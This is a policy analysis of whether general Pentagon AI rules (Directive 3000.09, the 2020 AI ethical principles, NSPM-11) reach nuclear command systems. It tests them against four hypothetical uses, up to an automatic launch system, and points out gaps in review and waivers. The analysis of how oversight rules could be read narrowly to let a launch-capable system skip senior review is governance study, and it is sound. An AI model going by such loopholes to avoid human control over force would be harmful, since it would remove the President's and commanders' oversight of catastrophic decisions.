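# How general Pentagon AI policies apply to nuclear command systems

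## Nuclear command and the rules that could govern AI in it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, procedures, sensors, networks and facilities that the United States uses to detect a nuclear attack, inform the President, and carry and authenticate his orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that it consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion to sustain and modernise it between 2025 and 2034.

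The United States also has general rules for military artificial intelligence. The best known are DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems; the AI ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020; and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding international text of 2023. Officials wrote all three for military AI at large, so it takes some reading to find out whether they reach the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, advise the President and carry a launch order. The same goes for the presidential memoranda, statutes and nuclear safety rules that might apply where the general rules stop. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used a secondary name, the Department of War.)

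### From warning to launch

The government keeps parts of the launch procedure secret. The most detailed public account is *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists that draws on interviews with Gen. Robert Kehler, a former head of U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

Planning for nuclear strikes starts years before any crisis. The President issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a set of strike options, the "black book", which stays near the President at all times. STRATCOM updates it as targets appear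 and disappear.

In a crisis, the first step is sensing. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars detect the missile later, in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

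Attack assessment comes next. A chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, divides warning and assessment into four stages:

1. Surveillance: sensors around the world detect, identify and report missile, air and space events.
2. Correlation: the system combines those reports with intelligence.
3. Warning: automated displays show the events, and staff confirm them by voice with the sensor sites.
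4. Assessment: the NORAD commander judges whether the information is valid and how likely it is that an attack on North America is under way.

Automation is therefore not new here, though the process ends with a named officer's judgement. The system also compares two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one kind of sensor is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. But as Knight-Boyle points out, a President under severe time pressure could decide before the radars have provided any data.

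If the warning looks credible, an emergency conference begins. Kehler says increasingly senior people join until someone brings in the President. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably call him immediately. The STRATCOM commander would likely brief the options. Once the President wants to discuss them, the officer running the Pentagon command centre opens a formal nuclear decision conference, where participants select, communicate and authenticate an order.

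The President can choose an option from the black book, ask for a different one, or wait. STRATCOM can build a new option with a few weapons fairly quickly, and lawyers would still review it on a shortened schedule. A crisis would leave no time to plan a new strike with hundreds of weapons.

The President then proves his identity with a code from a card called the "biscuit", and the command centre turns his order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order, and codes that unlock the weapons.

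Crews compare the authentication codes with those in their own safes and then carry out the order. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five two-person crews, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, so the other six officers could not prevent a launch by refusing. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people. Land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles could launch after about 15 minutes. Once launched, neither can be recalled.

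All of this has to happen very quickly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, drew up a minute-by-minute timeline, published by Global Zero (2020), in which the President hears briefings and deliberates from the tenth to the seventeenth minute. The command centre then needs about two minutes to format and send the order, and the crews need about two more to authenticate it. The Congressional Research Service similarly reports that a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. It adds that some analysts think the President would have less than ten minutes to decide.

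### The President's sole authority

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon states this as policy in DoD Directive 3150.02, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which covers the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The principle dates to a 1948 National Security Council paper, and its usual legal basis is the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. He may take advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Gen. Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

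Officers must refuse an illegal order, but it is hard to know how much of a check this is in practice. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

Presidents have also let other people make the decision in narrow circumstances. According to Knight-Boyle, the NORAD commander appears to have had delegated authority until 1992 to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence of American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Sole authority does not by itself settle whether a President could let a machine make the decision, and it places no conditions on the software that produces the information a President uses to decide.

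### Four example uses of AI

Four uses of AI serve here as test cases for the rules. They are illustrations. None of them describes a reported programme.

The first is a missile-warning classifier, software that uses satellite and radar data to assess whether an event is a missile launch, what kind of missile it is and where it is heading. It operates during the sensing and attack-assessment steps, before the NORAD commander gives a judgement. It gives no orders, but everyone later in the sequence would depend on its output.

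A tool that ranks strike options would come between the conference and the President's choice. Given the situation and the President's aims, it would rank the options in the black book or help STRATCOM assemble a new option. This is decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, though how free that decision remains is disputed. The Department of Defense included better decision support technology among its planned improvements to NC3, so this example is close to its stated aims.

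The third use is a tool that defends NC3 networks against intruders. Sensing, conferencing and transmission all run over these networks, so the tool does not belong to any single step. Older NC3 equipment was hard to attack through the internet because it was not connected, and the Pentagon expects cyber risk to grow as it moves systems to internet protocols. A defensive tool could respond to an intrusion by blocking traffic or isolating a machine, but a mistake at the wrong moment might cut a link needed to carry a warning or an order. This example is the closest to known activity. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts of military AI, observed that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but they named NC3 cybersecurity as an area of progress.

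The last kind of system orders a launch without a person. It would make the decision in place of the President, then authenticate and transmit the order. Human crews might or might not still carry out the launch. This extreme case is useful mainly for checking whether a rule forbids even this. Gen. Anthony Cotton, as STRATCOM commander, said that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and would keep a human in the loop.

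People often confuse these cases. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, complained in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a proposed restriction on AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons gets garbled into "no AI in NC3", which he called "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning but wants the decision itself to stay with the President. By his reasoning, the classifier is welcome and the launch system is unacceptable. The ranking tool is harder to judge because it is used in making the decision he wants to leave to the President.

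### Which rules bind, and who can undo them

The texts that might govern these uses differ a good deal in legal force. From strongest to weakest:

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto | The executive branch, including the President within constitutional limits | Congress, by a new statute; courts can strike it down |
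| Presidential memorandum | The President | The executive departments and agencies it addresses | The same President or a later one |
| DoD directive or instruction | The Pentagon's leadership, or a senior official within an assigned area | The Pentagon's own components, including the armed services and STRATCOM | The Pentagon's leadership, on its own initiative or on the President's order |
| Departmental memorandum | Usually the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The Pentagon components it addresses | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, including their successors |
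| Political declaration | The governments that endorse it | Nobody in law | Each government for itself |

A statute is the most durable instrument because it is the only one that takes an act of Congress to undo, but its wording matters as much as its rank. Congress can order an official to do something, as it did when it required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year. It can also enact a statement of policy, which records a view without assigning anyone a specific task.

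Presidential memoranda and executive orders seem to differ more in form than in substance, the Congressional Research Service concluded in *Executive Orders* (2014). Both can direct what agencies do, and both can be undone. A later President can generally revoke an earlier one's order, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if it rests on power that Congress delegated, as a shorter Congressional Research Service introduction, also titled *Executive Orders*, explains. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, lasted from October 2024 until June 2026, when President Trump replaced it with his own, NSPM-11. Presidential directives matter more than usual for nuclear command because the Department of Defense treats them as the authoritative source of NC3 requirements.

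The Pentagon governs itself through "issuances", which include directives, instructions and manuals. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the current instruction on how to write them, covers the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. STRATCOM is one of those commands, so a directive that covers NC3 would bind the people who run it day to day. It would not bind the President. It also would not bind the Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency runs the warhead programmes, because the Pentagon has to use federal regulations to direct another agency.

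The Secretary can make departmental policy outside that process by issuing a memorandum, which requires less coordination and fewer reviews. Pentagon staff distinguish this from a "directive-type memorandum", which is a formal issuance with an expiry date. In practice, a directive and a Secretary's memorandum differ less than their ranking suggests, because both bind the department and its leaders can drop either without asking Congress.

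Political declarations may not need Senate approval, and Congress is left with oversight, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They depend on the will of the governments behind them. In 2024, for example, the United States and China both stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but two years later the paper could not tell whether either country had taken any step in line with that statement.

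Some of the relevant rules are not public. The President's guidance on nuclear employment is classified, and the Pentagon keeps a separate classified website for issuances. Directive 3150.02 refers to another directive on nuclear command and control, S-5210.81, whose prefix marks it as secret. Classified rules may therefore fill gaps in the public texts, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

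### Coverage and demands

Two questions need separate answers for every text: does it cover NC3, and if so, what does it demand there?

Whether a rule covers a particular system usually depends on how the rule defines its terms. Directive 3150.02, for example, defines a "nuclear weapon system" as a nuclear weapon, its means of delivery, and the associated equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. It defines nuclear command and control separately, as the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. A warning satellite thousands of miles from the nearest warhead does not obviously fit the first definition, so a rule written only for nuclear weapon systems might not cover it.

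A rule's demands might include tests before the Pentagon fields a system, a senior official's approval, or a person's involvement at a particular step. The rule might also require only "appropriate" care and let whoever applies it decide what that means. A rule can cover all of NC3 but require very little, or set firm limits on weapons but not cover the software that reports an attack. Coverage and demands can also differ among the four example uses. A rule about machines that select and engage targets might cover the system that orders a launch but not the warning classifier, even though a false alarm from the classifier could lead a President to order the same launch.

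## DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. A few changes of wording between the two versions matter for nuclear command.

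The directive sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 rewrite, called the new version "not a major policy change" and said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change, but considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The new version added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the approval process. The Arms Control Association saw these additions as an attempt to make it easier to field such weapons.

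The word "nuclear" does not appear in the 2012 version of the directive, or in the rules or glossary of the 2023 version. The directive therefore has no special rules or exemption for nuclear weapons, and it covers any nuclear system that fits its general definitions.

### Scope and definitions

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design through testing to use in combat, and it binds STRATCOM along with the rest of the department. Seven things fall outside it:

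- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, autonomous or not
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The 2023 version added the last exclusion. It looks circular, but it confirms that the drafters expected the Pentagon to have autonomous systems that this directive would not govern.

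Under DoD Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can select targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Systems that an operator can override also count. The directive calls a weapon "operator-supervised" if an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is supposed to attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. One formation of enemy tanks might count as a specific group, but every tank of a certain model would be too general. The software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, prioritise the ones they select, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to the target.

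A weapon's category depends partly on how a military decides to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator makes the final decision to attack, so in practice the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon.

The directive refers readers to the DoD Dictionary, the military's official glossary, for the meaning of "weapon system." The dictionary has long defined the term as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, materials, services, personnel and means of delivery that make them self-sufficient. The directive's scope therefore depends largely on what counts as "related equipment."

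### Cyber defence, warning and advice

The tool that defends NC3 networks is the simplest of the four example uses because it is a cyberspace capability, which the directive excludes. The exclusion makes no exception for networks that carry nuclear warnings or launch orders. The directive requires cybersecurity in the weapons it covers, but that requirement does not apply to the tool.

Whether the directive covers the warning classifier and the tool that ranks strike options depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. A narrow reading includes only the weapon and the equipment that aims and fires it, which excludes software that reports an attack or advises the President. A broad reading also includes the software in warning and command networks as related equipment, because nuclear missiles are of little use without those networks.

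The broad reading has support beyond the dictionary. Under the directive, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include identifying possible targets and pointing them out to operators, which much decision support also does. The directive also refers to "networked defense" by a weapon located away from the installation it protects, so a weapon system need not be a single object. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make a related point in *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the human's role in targeting, whatever the system is made of.

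But the exclusions are hard to reconcile with the broad reading. A surveillance drone that finds targets for artillery is related equipment in the ordinary sense, yet the directive excludes it because it is unarmed. An early-warning satellite is also an unarmed platform, and it would be odd for the directive to exclude the satellite but cover the ground-based software that interprets its data.

The classifier has a further problem. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the classifier identifies incoming missiles so that people know about them. (If it also guided missile-defence interceptors, the directive could well cover that use.)

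The Pentagon also seems to treat NC3 as a separate subject. The Department of War's official index, *DoW Directives*, lists a secret directive on the NC3 enterprise, S-3730.02, dated May 2023. A different office is responsible for it than for 3000.09. This is weak evidence, since two directives can cover the same system. The secret directive may have its own rules on automation.

On balance, the text supports the narrow reading. This is fairly clear for the classifier but less so for the ranking tool, because ranking strike options is close to prioritising selected targets. However, the glossary lists prioritising selected targets as a function within a weapon system, and the ranking tool would be at a headquarters. The narrow reading also appears to be the usual one. Bondar and Mande complain that people still apply the definition to drones and munitions and overlook the software that directs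 them.

Even if the broad reading won, the ranking tool would not need senior approval under the directive. It would count as semi-autonomous because a person still chooses the option, and semi-autonomous weapons do not need that approval. The tool would have to meet the standards for testing and design, but would otherwise go through ordinary procurement.

### A system that orders a launch

The directive clearly covers a fully automated launch system. If software assessed an attack, chose a strike option and fired the missiles with no person involved, the software and missiles together would be an autonomous weapon system.

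The system is harder to classify if human crews still turn the keys. The crews are operators, and turning a key is arguably a "further intervention", so the system would not be attacking targets by itself and would not be autonomous. It would not be semi-autonomous either, because no operator would have selected the targets. Read literally, the glossary might not cover the software or the missiles under either definition. A sensible reviewer would consider whether the crews had any real choice, but the directive gives no guidance on that.

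Another hard case is a system that could fire only at targets from the black book of strike options. Its defenders could argue that people had already selected every target and that the software controlled only the "timing of when to fire", which a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. By that argument, a system able to start a nuclear war could avoid senior review.

I think that argument fails, but the 2023 rewrite made it harder to refute. A target in a contingency plan is only a candidate until the President orders a strike. The 2012 version defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which describes a launch decision well. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement", which planners could claim to have done years before a strike.

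### Preset missiles and uncrewed platforms

An ordinary ballistic missile that flies to a preset target fits the semi-autonomous category best, because people choose the target and the missile's guidance takes it there. The match is not exact, because the directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, and planners and the President choose the targets rather than the launch crew. Still, such a missile would clearly not count as autonomous in the directive's sense. The directive's general standards would apply to it, but the requirement for senior approval would not.

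The directive also covers uncrewed aircraft and submarines carrying nuclear weapons, because they are armed. Such a craft would be semi-autonomous if it could navigate by itself but attacked only targets a person had selected. If it could pick targets after setting out, it would be autonomous and would generally need senior approval. The directive does not prohibit nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

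Lost communications are a danger for a platform like this. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if the link failed, the weapon would not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

The omission has a limited effect because a weapon that begins selecting its own targets when the radio fails has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless an exemption applies. But the old rule prohibited this design in semi-autonomous weapons, while under the new text officials could approve it as an autonomous weapon.

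### Testing, approval and waivers

Every covered weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also undergo realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and try to interfere. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, check the weapon's resistance to cyberattack and, if it uses AI, verify that the AI is robust. Later changes to the software or operating environment may require more tests.

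NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, said that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 version has few detailed procedures, but it does contain testing requirements for AI in weapons.

Some of the design standards would suit nuclear warning software well. Operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be open to audit, and the relevant staff must be able to get an explanation of them. But on the narrow reading, these standards apply to the missile and not to the software that reports an attack.

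People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and weapon safety rules. For a nuclear weapon, the safety rules would presumably include those under Directive 3150.02. Any AI in the weapon must also comply with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research chief. At the development stage, they check that:

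- the design allows appropriate human judgment in planning and using the weapon
- the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or go back to an operator
- the design and the way commanders will use it take account of risks to people and things that are not targets
- safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity reduce the chance and consequences of failure
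- the test plans are strict enough for the possible consequences of an unintended attack
- there are plans to follow the AI ethical principles
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewing officials check its test results. Tests must show both how it performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Training must also be available, someone must monitor changes in the weapon's environment and data, and lawyers must have completed their review.

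A fully automatic launch system would have to pass both stages of review. Neither stage requires approval from the President, the Secretary of Defense or the STRATCOM commander, and STRATCOM has no seat of its own on the working group that supports the reviewers. The directive's approvals are in addition to those required by other policies, so nuclear rules could demand more. But under 3000.09 alone, three under secretaries and the Vice Chairman could approve the system between them.

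Officials can skip senior review for some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects, not people, to defend bases, ships, aircraft or deployed uncrewed vehicles. They can also skip it for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

These exemptions depend on a weapon's role, not its explosive power. This could matter because, by Knight-Boyle's account, the NORAD commander once had authority to use low-yield nuclear weapons in defence. If the United States built a new operator-supervised nuclear interceptor to protect an air base, the text of 3000.09 would not require senior review. That is a remote possibility, and other nuclear rules would still apply, but the gap is good evidence that the drafters were thinking about conventional weapons.

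The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The 2012 version listed the three reviewers of the time together as requesters and did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause does not exempt the legal review, although the directive separately requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The testing rules and the human-judgment standard still apply under a waiver.

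### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Directive 3000.09 defines a class of weapons that attack without further human involvement and explains how to get them approved. It does not impose a human-in-the-loop rule, which would require a person to take part before the system carries out each attack.

Commanders and operators can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires, such as when they decide whether to switch it on, or where and for how long it may operate. A ship's crew expecting an attack could activate a defensive gun and then let it shoot down missiles too fast for a person to handle. If the gun had passed its tests and the crew understood its limits, this could be an appropriate level of human judgment, even though nobody approved the individual shots.

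The directive does not define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon's operating environment. There is a reasonable case for this, since a decoy that jams a radar does not need the same supervision as a bomb over a city. But the vagueness means that nobody can tell from the standard alone whether a particular kind of control is enough.

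Pentagon statements have made the directive sound stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may accurately describe how US forces have used these weapons, but the directive's text does not require a human in the loop.

The same month, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, described a change in the military's targeting doctrine. The revised doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Neither would violate 3000.09 in principle. The directive already has a category for human-supervised autonomous weapons and exempts some of them from senior review.

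### Conventional rules and a launch decision

Reviewers could apply the directive's flexible standard strictly to nuclear weapons, deciding that the only appropriate level of human judgment over a launch is a deliberate decision by the President, made during the crisis. The requirement to match testing to the consequences of an unintended attack also gives them good grounds for rejecting an automatic launch system. But the directive does not require either conclusion, and several of its central ideas fit nuclear launch poorly.

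The most serious problem is that the directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements," a term that does not cover a strike ordered in response to a false warning. An unintended engagement is roughly an attack on people or things that commanders and operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a classifier mistook a space launch for an attack and the President ordered a strike in response, the missiles would hit the cities and bases he chose. The error would be catastrophic, but it would fall outside the directive's definition because the intended targets were hit, even though the reason for the attack was mistaken.

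It is also unclear whose judgment would count. The directive refers to commanders and operators, but the President decides whether to launch, and the directive does not bind him. A rule could therefore preserve ample judgment for missile crews without protecting the President's.

The timing of nuclear planning also makes the directive difficult to apply. Under the 2023 version, reviewers are to look at human judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for a weapon, a phrase absent from the 2012 version. This makes sense for conventional weapons, since a commander may plan a mission a few hours before it starts. But nuclear planners prepare options years ahead, for wars whose causes they cannot know, so they can judge which silo to aim at but not whether a future President should attack it.

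The directive's main safeguard against a weapon that goes wrong is also of little use in nuclear command systems. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within its limits, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. A drone circling over a battlefield can do this, but a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch. The safeguard would have to operate entirely before launch, while the system was determining whether an incoming attack was real.

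An automated nuclear launch system would also be difficult to test. Engineers can fire a conventional weapon at realistic targets and measure its errors. They can test parts of a launch system, and the directive encourages modelling and simulation, but nobody has data from real nuclear wars against which to check the system's decisions. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission objectives, but it does not set a level. An error rate that is tolerable for an anti-ship missile would be intolerable for a system that could start a nuclear war.

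The directive is best understood as a set of safety and approval procedures that might apply to some nuclear weapons. It would make an automatic launch system difficult to build if officials classified the system as an autonomous weapon and did not waive the review. But it cannot settle whether a machine should ever make the decision to launch.

### The order to revise it

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and required an annual review after that. The update was to make sure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems do not bypass commanders or their authority over operations. It also had to follow the memorandum's wider policy of speeding up military AI while keeping it reliable and controllable. The instruction to revise 3000.09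 includes nothing specific about nuclear weapons or NC3.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions and a deadline of June 26. He was worried that a rushed update would shorten testing or reduce human judgment. His questions were about:

- friendly fire from autonomous weapons or from the recommendations of AI decision support
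- whether adversaries might use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine US access to allied territory
- how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption against enemy attempts to manipulate these systems
- protection for civilians in host nations
- whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory
- which staff would deal with civilian harm from weapons and decision support

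Gallego did not mention nuclear weapons, but he asked about decision support separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The current definitions probably don't cover that kind of software. He had not heard back from Hegseth's office when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

Horowitz was less concerned about the revision. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He saw a good opportunity for Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law, as a Senate defence bill then proposed to do in part.

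Analysts mostly wanted better definitions. An article in Just Security proposed a limited update explaining how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group". For example, if a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether they may hunt for the individual tanks. The same question could arise with mobile nuclear missile launchers, which might move after a strike option is chosen but before the attack.

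The article also raised the question of how the directive applies to AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders. It noted that AI already advises on steps before and after a weapon fires, and that rules centred on the weapon itself may therefore face pressure to change. A revision that covered such advice could settle the status of the ranking tool, even if it were written only with conventional war in mind.

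Bondar and Mande proposed a bigger change, which would define autonomous weapon systems to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs other weapons. This would close much of the gap around the launch system, because software that chose targets and sent binding orders could count as a weapon even without missiles of its own.

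It is unclear how much further their proposal would go. They also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This seems to include the warning classifier, since a false report from it could lead to destruction. But their formal definition excludes the classifier, because it neither selects nor engages targets. If the Pentagon wanted the directive to cover nuclear warning software, it would do better to name that software explicitly.

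No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. In mid-August, the Department of War index still listed the January 2023 version with no changes. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was setting up the command that would use many of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. She listed milestones for its commander, robotics careers and legal authorities, but none for a new 3000.09.

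The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. It approved the new targeting doctrine in April without a public announcement, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. But the Pentagon cleared both earlier versions of 3000.09 for public release, and the 2023 text remains the latest version that outsiders can read.

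## The Pentagon's AI ethical principles and Responsible AI tenets

The Pentagon's AI ethical principles apply to AI in general, while Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. The principles are therefore the general rules most likely to cover a missile-warning classifier or a tool that ranks strike options, both of which probably fall outside the directive.

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The board spent 12 months on public listening sessions, interviews and exercises with Pentagon leaders. It recommended five principles in October 2019 and explained them in a long supporting document, *AI Principles*. The Secretary adopted an edited version by memorandum in February 2020. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that the department was then preparing to speed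 up its use of AI on the battlefield.

The adopted wording appears in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and, for the last two principles, in AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In short:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
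- Traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates. Its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers design AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that the department can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

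Some of the department's edits matter for nuclear command. The board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI as well as its use, but the department removed "outcomes". The board's version of "governable" also referred to systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior", while the adopted text refers only to unintended behavior. That still includes escalation, but the edit removed the only word in the five principles that referred to the risk of accidental escalation.

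Other edits made the principles broader. The board wrote that technical experts should understand an AI system, while the adopted text refers to "relevant personnel", which can include the officers who use the system. The board's version also covered only bias that would harm people. The adopted version has no such limit, so it could apply to a classifier that recognises one country's missiles better than another's.

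### Which nuclear systems the principles cover

The principles "apply to both combat and non-combat functions", according to *AI Ethical Principles*, a post by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which then ran the Pentagon's AI work. They do not exclude cyberspace, unarmed platforms or software that only gives advice.

The Pentagon's definition of AI is also broad. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes the definition, under which AI is the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, drawing conclusions, making predictions or taking action. A missile-warning classifier recognises patterns and a ranking tool draws conclusions, so the principles cover both. They would also cover the network-defence tool and the automatic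 launch system if they used AI. Of these four examples, Directive 3000.09 clearly covers only the launch system.

The principles might not cover a launch system built from fixed rules, such as an instruction to fire if certain sensors detect explosions and certain communication links fail. The Pentagon might decide that following such rules does not require human intelligence and that the system is therefore not AI. The Defense Innovation Board would probably have counted it as AI, because the board's working definition included expert systems and symbolic logic, both of which rely on rules that people write. But the department did not put that definition into the principles.

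Neither the board's five principles nor the adopted ones mention nuclear weapons. The board also doesn't mention them in its opening explanation of why the Pentagon needed AI ethics, although it describes the stakes as high and warns that much is unknown about how new AI systems will interact with old ones. The principles therefore give nuclear systems no exemption and no stricter treatment.

The principles also do not require a human in the loop. The "Responsible" principle calls for Pentagon personnel to exercise an appropriate level of judgment, but "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in Directive 3000.09, and the President is not one of those personnel. A fully automatic launch system would have trouble meeting the other four, but none of the five principles rules it out.

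### Who has to understand the warning

Traceability would first require the classifier's developers to document which satellite and radar data they used, how they labelled it, what they left out and how they chose the threshold for reporting a launch. Auditors could then check whether, for example, the training data contained any launches from mobile launchers in bad weather.

It is less clear what the officers on duty need to understand. A crew at a ground station might need to know which conditions cause the classifier to make errors. The NORAD commander would want to know why the software produced this particular result. The principle requires an understanding of the technology and its methods, which is different from an explanation of each result. A well-documented classifier could meet the standard and still give the commander only a probability that he has no time to question.

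The ranking tool raises a harder problem because its rankings depend on values. Someone must decide how much weight to give destroying enemy missiles, limiting civilian deaths, keeping weapons in reserve and leaving the enemy a way to stop fighting. Traceability would require the developers to write those weights down. An officer briefing the President could then explain that an option came first because the tool gave more weight to speed than to lower casualties. If the tool were a large language model, there might be no explicit weighting of these goals to write down.

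Two answers to GAO's survey of AI projects suggest that secrecy and commercial software make Responsible AI harder to implement. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, reports that a Marine Corps respondent found Responsible AI tools unavailable on classified networks. An Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models were not transparent about data, algorithms or model characteristics. Both problems could affect NC3, since much of it is classified and a contractor could well supply its software, although neither respondent was describing nuclear command.

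### Testing without real attacks

The reliability principle requires a system to be tested within its defined uses. The classifier's defined use is recognising a nuclear attack, and the United States has never experienced one.

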